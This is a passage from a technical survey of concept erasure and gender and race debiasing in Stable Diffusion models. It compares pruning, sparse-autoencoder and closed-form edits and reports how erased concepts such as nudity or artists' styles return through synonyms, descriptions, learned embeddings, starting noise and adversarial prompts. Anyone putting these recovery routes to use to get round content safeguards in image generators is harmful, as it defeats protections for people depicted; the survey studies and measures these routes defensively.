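For each of five painters, Chavhan and colleagues generated images from 50 prompts that combined a painting's title with the painter's name. The table gives each edited model's CLIP score on these prompts, followed by its score on COCO captions. Selective Amnesia, like ESD, is a fine-tuning method.

| Method | CLIP score, erased painters | FID, COCO | CLIP score, COCO |
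|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 42.1 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 34.1 | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 27.1 | 14.7 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 15.7 | 31.3 |
| MACE | 28.2 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 16.9 | 29.9 |

ConceptPrune erased the painters' styles most thoroughly but also did the most damage to images from ordinary prompts. Selective Amnesia erased the styles almost as well and left the COCO scores nearly unchanged, though it needs extensive training.

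The number of nude images generated from the I2P prompts fell from 796 to 47, a 94.1% reduction, compared with 88% for ESD and 85.6% for UCE. Gandikota and colleagues had measured only a 49% reduction for UCE when they edited the word "nudity" alone, so this comparison probably used a longer list of terms or different detector settings.

On the ten Imagenette objects, a classifier recognised the erased class in 1.7% of images after pruning, slightly fewer than after UCE and far fewer than after ESD. It recognised the other classes in 85.9% of images. Chavhan and colleagues copied their figures for UCE and ESD from earlier work, in which the unedited model scored only 78.2%. Without a score for the unedited model in their own setup, the 85.9% doesn't show how much pruning harmed the model's ability to generate the other classes.

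To erase several objects at once, the method combines their masks and removes every weight that appears in any of them. This left 7% of the erased objects recognisable, compared with 4% for UCE. Chavhan and colleagues say their method kept more of the model's general ability, but the evidence is mixed. Its FID was slightly better (17.5 against 17.7), while its CLIP score on COCO captions was worse (29.9 against 31.0). The researchers expect quality to suffer when very many concepts are erased, because each one can only add to the weights removed.

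### Neurons that serve several concepts

ConceptPrune relies on the assumption that the weights it removes do little else. Zhang and colleagues object that a neuron associated with one concept may be critical for others, and their own tests of ConceptPrune on SD 1.4 support this objection. Across the ten object classes, pruning left 5.7% of targets recognisable, slightly fewer than UCE did. But accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 32.5 percentage points with pruning, from 85.9% to about 53%, compared with 6.7 points with UCE. In the tests on painters, pruning lost 16.7 points on the painters that weren't targeted, and UCE lost 1.1.

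These results are hard to reconcile with the 85.9% that Chavhan and colleagues report after pruning. Chavhan and colleagues tuned the share of weights to remove for each concept, while Zhang and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, may have used settings that suited the pruning method less well. Retention also seems to vary a lot between models. After the English springer was removed, the other classes were recognisable in 93.7% of images in Chavhan and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which used version 1.5, and in 80.1% in the final paper, which used version 1.4 for this test.

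In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, removing the tench lowered the score on the other classes by 34.3 points. None of those classes resembles a fish, so overlap between similar concepts can't explain the drop. The choice of reference prompts might. "A tench in a park" differs from "a park" in having a distinct object as well as in having a tench specifically. Hidden units that help to draw objects in general would therefore be more active for the target prompt, and the rule would mark their weights. Comparing the tench with another object in the same park should avoid this, though neither paper tests it.

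The prompts for painters have a similar flaw. "A cat" has no painter's style, so units that respond to brushwork in general would look specific to Rembrandt. Removing Rembrandt lowered the other painters' scores by 23.3 points, while removing Van Gogh lowered them by only 8.9. For Van Gogh, Chavhan and colleagues also found little difference between the methods, with an average CLIP score of 30.2 on four other painters after pruning and 30.3 after UCE. They acknowledge damage to closely related concepts, such as when removing the English springer also removed a few related dog breeds.

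*Forget-It-All* (2026) selects weights more strictly. It combines each weight's scores across the denoising steps, which favours weights that respond to the target strongly and consistently rather than at a single step. A weight must then rank highly both within its channel and within the whole layer.

Better selection cannot help if the same neuron serves two concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), a study of concept erasure in classifiers, found that some neurons take different values for different concepts, while others take similar values for several. It proposes weakening a neuron most when its value falls in a range specific to the target concept. Pruning can't make that distinction, because setting a weight to zero blocks the neuron's contribution at every value.

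### A "single neuron" that is a learned feature

Several recent methods replace the neuron with a unit intended to work better. *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppressing one neuron is enough to remove nudity. This "neuron" is a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, rather than one of the model's own neurons. The autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. It takes vectors of 768 numbers from the ninth block of SD 1.4's text encoder and rewrites each one using at most 32 of 3,072 features. A single feature can therefore draw on all 768 of the encoder's neurons in that layer.

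To find the right feature, they had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". The score for feature $i$ is

$$s_i = f_i\,\bar z_i$$

where $f_i$ counts the token positions at which the feature is active and $\bar z_i$ is its average activation. A feature qualifies only if it is active for the target prompts and completely inactive for their counterparts. This is a much stricter test than ConceptPrune's, which accepts any increase. With $d_i$ for the direction that belongs to the top-scoring feature and $z_i$ for its activation on words for the concept, the method changes the text features $h$ to

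$$h' = h - \lambda\, z_i\, d_i$$

The method subtracts a direction from the text features without pruning anything. It needs a trained autoencoder but can reuse it for other concepts.

On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detections fell from 646 to 25, compared with 186 for UCE and 102 for MACE. Suppressing the top 20 features instead of one lowered the count only to 17. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.34 to 30.97. But the autoencoder was trained on 30,000 prompts that included I2P, so its features may fit these test prompts unusually well.

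Violence was harder to remove. The share of violent images fell from 40.1% to 17.7%. That was better than UCE (23.3%) but worse than ESD (16.7%) and RECE (14.2%), a method that repeats a closed-form edit. He and colleagues show only sample images for guns and knives, and they did not test removing painters or celebrities.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, found that ordinary sparse autoencoders often split a concept across many features. To prevent this, they label the concepts during training so that the autoencoder learns to assign each one to a single feature. The one-to-one match therefore comes from this training rather than from the image generator. On the objects in UnlearnCanvas, they report a 9.22% improvement over the best earlier method based on sparse autoencoders, and a 28.4% improvement when removing nine objects in sequence.

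*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) also uses learned features instead of neurons, arguing that selecting neurons, as ConceptPrune does, often disturbs unrelated concepts. Learned features reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, since *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* found that their activations overlap too.

### What pruning reaches beyond the text projections

The feed-forward layers process the image features after cross-attention has added information from the prompt. Removing weights in these layers can therefore suppress a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it, whereas edits tied to particular words often miss such cases.

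The painting titles give some evidence of this. UCE redirects "Dalí", but the title of a famous painting may still bring back his style, much as *The Starry Night* survived the text-encoder edits that removed Van Gogh. For Dalí, UCE's images matched their prompts less well than the original model's in only 8% of cases, compared with 92% for ConceptPrune. Some of that difference may be because pruning damaged the painting's subject as well as its style.

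Chavhan and colleagues applied the same pruning rule to other parts of the model. The object columns below are averages over four classes (parachute, English springer, French horn and tench).

| Matrices pruned | Erased objects recognised | Other objects recognised | Reduction in nude images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, second matrix | 2.2% | 82.8% | 94.1% |
| Feed-forward, first matrix | 32.8% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
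| Cross-attention values | 29.4% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| Text encoder, feed-forward | 24.0% | 62.9% | 9.1% |

Pruning the attention keys distorted objects and textures too badly to be scored. The gap between the image side and the text side is largest for nudity, which agrees with the earlier comparison of ESD-u and ESD-x. The ranking applies only to pruning, because UCE removes objects well by editing the same value projections that respond poorly to pruning.

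Pruning also disables neurons that other methods leave intact but inactive. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that, after models were fine-tuned to erase a concept, some neurons no longer responded to ordinary prompts for it but became active again with adversarial ones. Cutting the connections from these neurons should make the concept harder to recover. However, adversarial prompts still produced nudity in 64.8% of attempts on ConceptPrune, compared with 93.2% on UCE.

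## Balancing gender, race and age

Correcting a stereotype requires a different kind of change from pruning, which can only remove something from a model. When SD 1.4 drew "A photo of a CEO", only 4% of the images showed women. Debiasing aims to raise that share without removing either men or CEOs, so after the edit, the same prompt has to produce women for some seeds and men for others. The least-squares formulas that erase concepts can do this if they move a profession's output only part of the way towards another output.

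### TIME: partway to "a female CEO"

For each profession, Orgad and colleagues took a target prompt such as "A CEO" and added the less common gender to form the anchor, "A female CEO". A perfect fit to the anchor would replace one extreme with the other, because "A female CEO" produces almost only women. In erasure, by contrast, a closer fit is usually better.

They used TIME's regulariser to stop partway. For a single target embedding $c$, the output covers this fraction of the distance to the anchor's output:

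$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \lambda}$$

A binary search found a separate $\lambda$ for each of 35 professions, to aim for equal numbers of men and women, as counted using CLIP, in images generated from prompts such as "A photo of a CEO". The chosen values ranged from 0.01 for "housekeeper", which the model depicted as a woman 99% of the time, to 1,000,000 for "clerk", which needed almost no change.

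The test used five other prompts per profession, such as "A CEO laughing". With $p$ for the share of women, the score is the deviation from an equal split,

$$\Delta = \frac{|p - 0.5|}{0.5}$$

which is 0 for perfect balance and 1 if every image shows the same gender. The table gives the percentage of women for six professions and the mean deviation for all 35.

| Profession | Unedited | Edited separately | All edited together |
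|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 4.0% | 35.2% | 33.3% |
| Farmer | 2.4% | 49.6% | 33.3% |
| Lawyer | 28.8% | 61.6% | 50.0% |
| Hairdresser | 72.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| Teacher | 84.8% | 35.2% | 25.0% |
| Housekeeper | 99.2% | 56.0% | 83.3% |
| Mean deviation | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Editing each profession separately halved the deviation, although the edits overshot for teachers and lawyers, and 92% of nurses were still women. Editing all the professions together with a single $\lambda$ lost most of the benefit. The edits interfered with one another, most strongly when the professions shared a stereotype. For example, making software developers more often female also made CEOs more often female.

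After the edits, images still mostly showed the gender stated in the prompt. When the edits were towards men, prompts for "a female" member of the profession still produced women in 99.7% of images. When the edits were towards women, the share of men in images from prompts for "a male" member fell from 94% to 88.4%.

Orgad and colleagues got a better score with a much simpler method, which left the model alone and added "male" or "female" to each prompt at random. The mean deviation was 0.14, and even a perfectly fair model would have a deviation of about 0.13 because of random variation in samples of 40 images. They object that a production system would need further rules to use this method, for instance to avoid changing "a pregnant doctor" to "a male pregnant doctor". The model edited for "physician" drew only women when given "a pregnant doctor".

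### Why one fixed shift changes the proportions

An edited matrix changes a prompt's keys and values in the same way for every seed, so the edit cannot assign women to some seeds and men to others. It can still change the proportions of women and men because some seeds are closer than others to producing a woman.

In a simple model of how this could work, each seed has a number that measures how strongly its starting noise favours a woman for a given prompt, and the image shows a woman if that number is above zero. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, adding $s$ to each of them changes the share of women from $\Phi(\mu)$ to $\Phi(\mu + s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 4% corresponds to $\mu = -1.75$.

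| Shift | Share of women |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 1.75 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 96% |

The shift changes the result only for seeds that it moves past zero. Each seed still gives the same picture every time, so the balance exists only across many seeds. Guidance probably helps keep the outcomes distinct by amplifying whatever tendency appears in the early steps.

The model also explains why each profession needs its own setting and why balanced professions are the easiest to disturb. A shift of half a unit adds seven points to a share of 4% but 19 points to a share of 50%, because many more seeds lie close to zero there. A slight spillover from an edit to "developer" could therefore leave construction workers almost entirely male but unbalance a profession that was already even.

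Other words in the prompt also change the starting point. Orgad and colleagues found 76% women for "A painting of a designer" but 16% for "a designer laughing". In the simple model these prompts are 1.7 units apart, and shifting both equally leaves that gap unchanged. Even if the two averaged 50%, one would show about 80% women and the other 20%. Some methods avoid this problem by intervening during generation, when they can limit steering to the number of images needed to reach the desired ratio.

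### Debias-VL: shrinking the gender direction

In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) changed the text embeddings instead of the generator's weights. Their method, which later papers call Debias-VL, multiplies every prompt's embedding by one fixed matrix before passing it to the generator.

The matrix comes from pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Number the pairs from 1 to $n$, and let $d_k$ be the difference between the two embeddings of pair $k$ and $z_0$ the original embedding of a prompt. The new embedding $z$ should stay close to $z_0$ and be equally similar to both members of each pair, which means that its dot product with every $d_k$ should be near zero:

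$$\min_z\; \|z - z_0\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(d_k^\top z)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$z = \Big(I + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k d_k^\top\Big)^{-1} z_0$$

With a single pair whose difference is $d$, this divides the embedding's component along $d$ by $1 + \lambda\|d\|^2$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if $d = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 3$, the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(0.15, 0.8)$.

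For image classifiers, Chuang and colleagues also project out the attribute directions completely. They omit that step for generators because the goal is to balance gender, not remove it. The remaining matrix still shrinks the gender direction in every prompt, including those that deliberately state a gender. It reduced the average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt from 0.56 to 0.14, so it may weaken explicit requests as well as stereotypes.

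They tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 100 job titles from GPT-4, using 80 to compute the matrix and 20 for testing. They measured imbalance as the distance between the observed shares and equal shares, the square root of the summed squared differences. The highest possible value is 0.71 for two genders and 0.89 for the five racial categories they used (White, Asian, Black, Indian and Latino). CLIP classified 100 images for each profession, and human annotators labelled 25 for each of the unseen professions. Results for the unseen professions were:

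| Attribute and judge | Unedited | With Debias-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, CLIP | 0.412 | 0.354 |
| Gender, people | 0.472 | 0.372 |
| Race, CLIP | 0.528 | 0.455 |
| Race, people | 0.723 | 0.589 |

The matrix works for professions it was not computed from, but the gains are modest. The more common gender's share of images, as counted by CLIP, fell from 79% to 75%. The gains are probably small because the method makes a prompt's embedding neutral without checking what the generator draws from it. An embedding equally close to "male doctor" and "female doctor" can still produce mostly men if most of the doctors in the training pictures were men.

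### UCE: measuring the images and correcting

Gandikota and colleagues put the images into the calculation. For a profession with embedding $c_i$ and attributes with embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_p$, such as "male" and "female", the desired output is

$$v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}\big(c_i + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p\big)$$

No formula gives the right amounts $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_p$, so a loop finds them:

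1. The current model generates images for each profession on the edit list, and CLIP estimates the share of each attribute.
2. If every share is within five percentage points of the desired one, the profession moves from the edit list to the preserve set.
3. For the other professions, the software sets each $\alpha_j$ in proportion to the gap between the current and desired shares, and computes the shifted keys and values.
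4. UCE's formula solves for new matrices that produce these outputs and keep those of the preserve set.
5. The loop starts again with the new matrices and ends when the edit list is empty.

Each round starts from the matrices of the round before, so small shifts add up until the images reach the target. Each of the two sets of shares adds up to one, so the amounts in each round add up to zero. With two genders, the shift is therefore a multiple of "female" minus "male", and whatever the two embeddings have in common cancels out.

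The printed algorithm sets $\alpha_j = \eta\,(\text{current} - \text{desired})$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If 6% of generated CEOs are women and the target is 50%, this gives $-0.44\eta$ for "female" and $+0.44\eta$ for "male", so a positive $\eta$ would make the CEOs even more male. Reaching the target requires either desired minus current or a negative $\eta$. The published results do move towards balance, so the printed line is presumably a slip that the original code didn't share. Anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to reverse the sign.

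Gandikota and colleagues' code lets the user set each group's share, and their instructions use 0.5 for each gender as an example. The debiasing command works with Stable Diffusion, including SDXL. For FLUX, the instructions list commands for erasing and moderating concepts but none for debiasing.

### Results for 36 professions

The main test uses professions from WinoBias, a dataset about gender stereotypes that draws on US labour statistics. Gandikota and colleagues generated 250 images for each profession and classified them with CLIP. They report 35 professions in the text of their paper but list 36 in the full table. Concept Algebra, one of the methods compared, manipulates the model's representations during generation. The last column below converts the mean deviation into the average share of whichever gender is more common.

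| Method | Mean deviation | More common gender |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.67 | 83.5% |
| Debias-VL | 0.55 | 77.5% |
| TIME | 0.44 | 72% |
| Concept Algebra | 0.43 | 71.5% |
| TIME with a preserve set | 0.31 | 65.5% |
| UCE | 0.22 | 61% |
| UCE, with erasure and moderation | 0.27 | 63.5% |

The preserve set accounts for more than half of UCE's lead over TIME. With the preserve set, TIME came closer to balance than UCE for 14 of the professions, including CEOs and salespeople. The last row is for a model in which the same edit also erased artists' styles and moderated nudity. These additions reduced balance relatively little.

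Some individual results are excellent. Construction workers went from a deviation of 1.00 to 0.06, and cooks from 0.82 to 0.03. Developers remained at 0.51, however, and three professions became less balanced:

| Profession | Before UCE | After UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Writer | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Clerk | 0.10 | 0.23 |

These three were among the most balanced to begin with. "Counselor" was already within the five-point tolerance, so the loop should have moved it to the preserve set in the first round. But UCE penalises changes to preserved outputs without preventing them, and the loop stops generating images for a profession once it is in the preserve set, so later edits can unbalance it undetected. In the simple model of seeds, half a unit of spillover would take a balanced profession to a deviation of 0.38, close to the deviation for counselors.

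The tolerance corresponds to a deviation of 0.10, and only ten of the 36 professions finished at or below that. Chance explains little of the excess, since at this sample size it would add only about 0.05 to a perfectly balanced profession's score. An obvious improvement would be to recheck the frozen professions in later rounds and resume editing any that have drifted.

Comparing scores across papers requires caution here too. For bakers generated by unedited models, Orgad and colleagues report a deviation of 0.13, while Gandikota and colleagues report 0.81. For janitors, they report 0.18 and 0.91. Different prompts probably explain much of the gap, since the share of women changes so much depending on whether the prompt describes a designer as laughing.

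### Race, age and combinations

UCE's formula accepts any number of attributes, and Gandikota and colleagues used it to vary the race of people in professional roles. They judged the results only by eye because they consider both CLIP and people too unreliable at classifying race. Their sample images show more variety after the edit, but they give no counts. Their racial categories are also unclear. They cite the US government's standard but list "American Indian" and "Native American" separately, although the two terms usually refer to the same people.

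The human labels for Debias-VL are therefore the better evidence on race, and they suggest that the problem is larger than CLIP indicates. They give a score of 0.723, which a model would get if about 85% of the people in its images belonged to one group and the rest were evenly divided among the others. CLIP's score of 0.528 corresponds to about 67% in one group. People labelled fewer images than CLIP did, but that can explain only a little of the difference.

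Editing one attribute can also change the balance of another. In samples of 100 images, Gandikota and colleagues found that 48% of the people drawn for "a black person" were male, compared with 96% for "a native american person". Suppose an edit raises the share of Native Americans among doctors from zero to 20%, and 96% of those Native American doctors are male. If the other doctors are half men and half women, 59% of all doctors will be men. A gender edit could restore the overall balance by increasing the number of women of other races, while nearly all the Native American doctors remained men.

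To prevent this, an editor could treat each combination, such as "black woman" or "Asian man", as its own attribute. Five races and two genders make ten groups with a target of 10% each. The loop's tolerance would then be far too loose, because it would accept a group at 5%, half its intended share.

Neutral words in a prompt can shift the gender balance, just as attributes can. The prompt "person" gave 50% men and "successful person" gave 88%, so balancing "doctor" does not guarantee balance for "successful doctor".

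Age has rarely been measured. It was not measured in the tests of TIME and UCE, and Chuang and colleagues measured it only in image search, where CLIP ranks real photographs against phrases such as "a photo of a smart person". In the top 1,000 results, the most overrepresented age group had about 2.2 times its equal share before their correction and 1.9 times after it. With a larger CLIP model, the figure fell only from 2.0 to 1.9. Researchers have controlled age in a diffusion model by fine-tuning it to generate 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race, but that method requires training.

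### CLIP as both guide and judge

UCE uses CLIP both to decide when a profession is balanced and to score the finished model, so the score cannot reveal CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP tended to label men with long hair as women, UCE could reach its target by making the model generate more men with long hair. TIME has the same weakness because it also uses CLIP to guide its search for $\lambda$. Orgad and colleagues dropped the profession "mover" because CLIP could not classify the figures.

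A specialised classifier is not necessarily better. Chuang and colleagues tried one trained on FairFace, a collection of labelled photographs of faces, and found that it performed poorly on generated images. Their human annotators confirmed the improvement in gender balance that CLIP had measured, which is some reassurance about Debias-VL, but UCE's larger gains have not been checked in this way.

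All of these tests also sort people into men and women. The Orgad and Gandikota teams both acknowledge that this excludes non-binary people, but they worry that editing towards a supposed non-binary appearance would create a new stereotype. A classifier cannot solve this problem, because pictures don't reliably show gender identity.

### Which ratio to aim for

Tests of all three methods use equal shares as the standard of fairness. The argument is that images of professions appear in advertising and the media, where a model that draws only 4% of CEOs as women reinforces a stereotype. Orgad and colleagues describe their goal as a model that makes no assumption about gender, but any model that draws people will produce some ratio of men to women, and aiming for 50 to 50 is also a choice.

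One alternative to equal shares is to match the actual workforce. The WinoBias list classes "tailor" as stereotypically female, but SD 1.4 drew mostly men, so Orgad and colleagues relabelled the profession to fit the model. Equal shares would mean adding women until they made up half of the images, whereas matching a mostly female workforce would mean adding more. However, using workforce ratios would carry existing inequalities into the generated images. These ratios also vary by country and change over time, so an edit based on US figures would be wrong for users elsewhere.

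What counts as an equal split by race depends on which racial categories the editor uses. The five categories in the Debias-VL tests include Latino and Indian people, while UCE's categories include neither. An equal split would make a fifth of the generated doctors Latino under the first scheme and set no target for them under the second. It would also show small groups far more often than they occur in most populations, which some users would welcome for the visibility and others would call inaccurate.

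A similar disagreement applies to spillover, where editing one profession changes another. If an edit that produces more female developers also produces more female CEOs, an editor who wants to weaken the stereotype in general may welcome this, while one who has set a precise ratio for each profession will count it as an error. Orgad and colleagues leave open whether the effect is desirable. The formula works with any target ratio, so whoever edits the model chooses it, and people who use the model later may not know what it was.

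## Routes that reach a concept after the edit

An edit to the key and value projections changes only how the model responds to certain text embeddings. An erased concept can therefore come back if a prompt produces embeddings that the edit barely affects, or if information about the concept enters the model through something other than text.

### What the weight change does to a new prompt

For a single target with embedding $c$ and desired output $v^*$, UCE's weight change multiplied by any other embedding $x$ is

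$$\Delta W x = (v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\,(c^\top A^{-1} x)$$

The second bracket is a single number, the overlap between $x$ and the target as adjusted for the preserve set. If it is zero, $x$ produces the same keys and values as before the edit.

Take three dimensions, with the identity as the original matrix. The concept's name has the embedding $(1, 0, 0)$, the anchor is $(0, 1, 0)$, and a description that never uses the name has the embedding $(0.2, 0, 0.98)$. The smallest change that redirects the name gives

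$$\Delta W x = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0 \\ 0.98 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ 0.2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The description now produces $(0, 0.2, 0.98)$. Its output has moved a fifth as far as the name's, and its large third component is unchanged. If that component made the U-Net draw the concept, the U-Net will still draw it from the description.

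Adding more phrasings to the target list closes some of these routes. The edit then also covers weighted averages of the listed embeddings, because a matrix that sends two embeddings to the anchor's output sends their weighted averages there too. A preserve set keeps routes open, because a null-space guarantee that outputs for ordinary words stay unchanged also applies to any description of the concept whose embeddings are weighted sums of those words' embeddings.

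How much real descriptions overlap with a name depends on the text encoder, so it can't be derived from the algebra alone. Tests with synonyms show how much the overlap varies. When Lu and colleagues erased "deer" or "frog" with UCE, synonyms brought the animal back slightly less often than the name did. For "ship", the rate rose from 6.13% with the name to 21.44% with synonyms, and for "truck" it rose from 20.58% to 50.00%. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erased objects also reappear when a prompt names a subclass or adds attributes such as color and size.

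### EMMA: descriptions that avoid the name

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested this on a larger scale, using 206 concepts in five domains: everyday objects, celebrities, art styles, company logos and the unsafe themes of I2P. ChatGPT wrote synonyms where they exist, and short and long descriptions that avoid the concept's name. Human raters checked that the descriptions matched the concepts. The researchers generated 30 images per prompt and used a separate classifier for each domain. The table gives the percentage of images that still showed the target.

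| Domain | Prompt | Unedited SD 1.4 | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Name | 94.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Objects | Long description | 76.8 | 26.2 | 29.5 |
| Art styles | Name | 67.8 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Art styles | Long description | 10.9 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Logos | Name | 42.7 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| Logos | Long description | 15.8 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Unsafe themes | Name | 52.9 | 37.6 | 18.6 |
| Unsafe themes | Long description | 39.4 | 33.3 | 34.5 |

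MACE removes objects almost completely when the prompt names them, but they still appear in nearly 30% of images generated from long descriptions of them. That is less than half the unedited model's rate, evidently because CLIP's embeddings of many descriptions overlap with its embedding of the object's name.

MACE removed objects more effectively than UCE when prompts used the object's name or a synonym, but it lost this advantage when prompts described the object, even though its first stage edits the tokens that carry residual information. Relative to the unedited model, MACE left 1.5% of the objects with names, 16% with synonyms, 33% with short descriptions and 38% with long ones. UCE left 18% with names and between 31% and 34% with each of the three kinds of indirect prompt.

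The edits failed most clearly on unsafe themes, where each removed less than a sixth of the images that long descriptions produced. This fits the earlier finding that a prompt can imply nudity without using any word close to it. More than half of the images of logos and art styles from long descriptions also remained. These percentages are relative to a low baseline, though, and some of the detections could be classifier errors that no edit would reduce.

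As Wei and colleagues point out, the celebrity results provide little evidence on how well erasure withstands indirect prompts. Unedited SD 1.4 drew the right person from only 4.0% of short descriptions and 7.5% of long ones, so a high erasure score on such prompts mostly reflects the original model's limits rather than the edit.

A broader edit would block more descriptions of the removed concept, but would probably harm more neighbouring concepts. After UCE removed an object, the model generated randomly chosen objects correctly in 93.4% of images and objects that look similar to the removed one in 86.0%. For MACE, these figures were 91.6% and 79.4%. The unedited model scored about 94% on both.

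### Inputs that do not come from a prompt

The edits also leave the convolution and self-attention layers unchanged. Convolutions turn coarse image features into finer ones, and self-attention lets positions in the image exchange information. Together with the feed-forward layers, they draw an airplane when the keys and values carry the signal for one, and they can still do so if that signal comes from another source.

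Two kinds of input can still supply the concept without using the words that the edit redirected. Image-editing tools often start from noise computed from an existing picture, and this noise retains much of the picture's content. Personalisation tools learn a new embedding from example pictures, so a user can generate a particular object or style without having a word for it.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared learned embeddings and starting noise with ordinary prompts in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes from SD 1.4 with UCE and two methods that use training, ESD and Receler. Receler trains small added modules against adversarial prompts. They then used an object detector to count how often the erased object appeared. Some of the learned embeddings and starting noise came from the original model, which approximates someone with no access to the edited weights.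 The rest came from the edited model. The starting noise figures are for images generated without any text.

| Input | UCE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 18.5% | 26.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 36.9% | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, from the original model | 35.7% | 41.2% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, from the edited model | 90.4% | 91.1% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise, from the original model | 95.2% | 57.3% | 79.0% |
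| Starting noise, from the edited model | 94.9% | 92.9% | 94.4% |

The unedited model drew the objects in 96.1% of images for ordinary prompts, so UCE has almost no effect without text. UCE did far worse than ESD on noise from the original model, probably because its edit is precise. It barely changes the response to the empty prompt, so noise computed with the original model leads to nearly the same picture in the edited one. When the prompt named the target, the edit took effect again and the objects appeared less often. But with noise from the edited model, they still appeared in more than half of the images for all three methods.

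Noise computed from a photograph of a ship already contains most of the photograph, so a model that is good at reconstructing pictures in general might recover it without having learned anything about ships. A high rate in the last two rows therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model retains information about what a ship looks like. A model trained without any pictures of ships would be the natural control.

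Weng and colleagues propose adding fresh noise during generation to the part of the image where the original model's attention locates the target. In tests without text, this reduced UCE's rate from 94.9% to 54.4%. Like CARE, the method has to be applied whenever the model runs.

Weng and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning an edited model on a few examples can also bring the concept back.

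### Why changing keys and values cannot close the text-free route

With an empty prompt, classifier-free guidance has no effect, so the image depends only on the starting noise, the empty prompt's keys and values, and the weights outside the edited projections. If an edit leaves those keys and values unchanged, the edited model therefore produces the same image as the original model from any starting noise.

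SPEED deliberately keeps the response to the empty prompt unchanged. An edit to the keys and values alone cannot do this and also prevent a concept from returning when no text is given. This limit also applies to PURE, which removes directions from the keys and values regardless of which words produced them.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, measured how often erased concepts could be recovered without text after several of these edits. Ordinary prompts recovered Van Gogh's style in 4% of images after MACE and 18% after RECE. Without text, both figures rose to 72%, close to the unedited model's 76%. Text-free recovery of nudity was 42.4% for the unedited model, 41.5% for UCE and RECE, and 43.2% for MACE.

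Training the text encoder does no better here, even if nobody restores the original encoder. After AdvUnlearn, adversarial prompts recovered Van Gogh's style in at most 2% of images, but a learned embedding recovered it in 44% and generation without text in 68%.

Xiang and colleagues' own method fine-tunes the model on pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without it. Each pair teaches the model to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second, both with the prompt and without it. They repeated the training while changing different parts of the model:

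| Layers trained | Van Gogh recovered without text | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 46% | 21.1 |
| All cross-attention projections | 2% | 17.4 |
| Self-attention only | 0% | 14.2 |
| All attention projections | 0% | 14.7 |

Training only the key and value projections reduced text-free recovery, but it could only do this by changing the response to the empty prompt, which affects every other image. This probably explains why it also gave the worst FID (the unedited model's is 14.0). Including the other cross-attention projections, which process image features, nearly eliminated recovery.

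These tests are small, with 50 cases for Van Gogh, and Xiang and colleagues developed both the text-free test and the method that does best on it. COCO captions are also a poor way to measure the effect on other painters' styles. That effect could be large, because the training pairs replace Van Gogh's paintings with realistic pictures, which might weaken painterly styles in general.

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) proposes a closed-form solution to the same problem. Its first formula redirects the concept in cross-attention and weakens the response to nearby embeddings that an audit identified as likely to bring the concept back. Its second formula shrinks the self-attention projections to suppress visual patterns that the first edit leaves behind. Every image uses self-attention, so this shrinking has to be selective enough to spare other concepts.

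### Blocking the path or removing the ability

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure methods might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edited model avoids the concept when prompted for it but can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input, and produces something similar instead.

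They tested the distinction on ten objects and three painting styles in SD 1.4. Alongside UCE and ESD, they included gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make images of the target less likely, and STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts that it finds itself. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target. The fifth column covers images that the original model began and an edited model completed, and the last column gives recognition of unrelated concepts.

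| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Learned embedding | Partly finished image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
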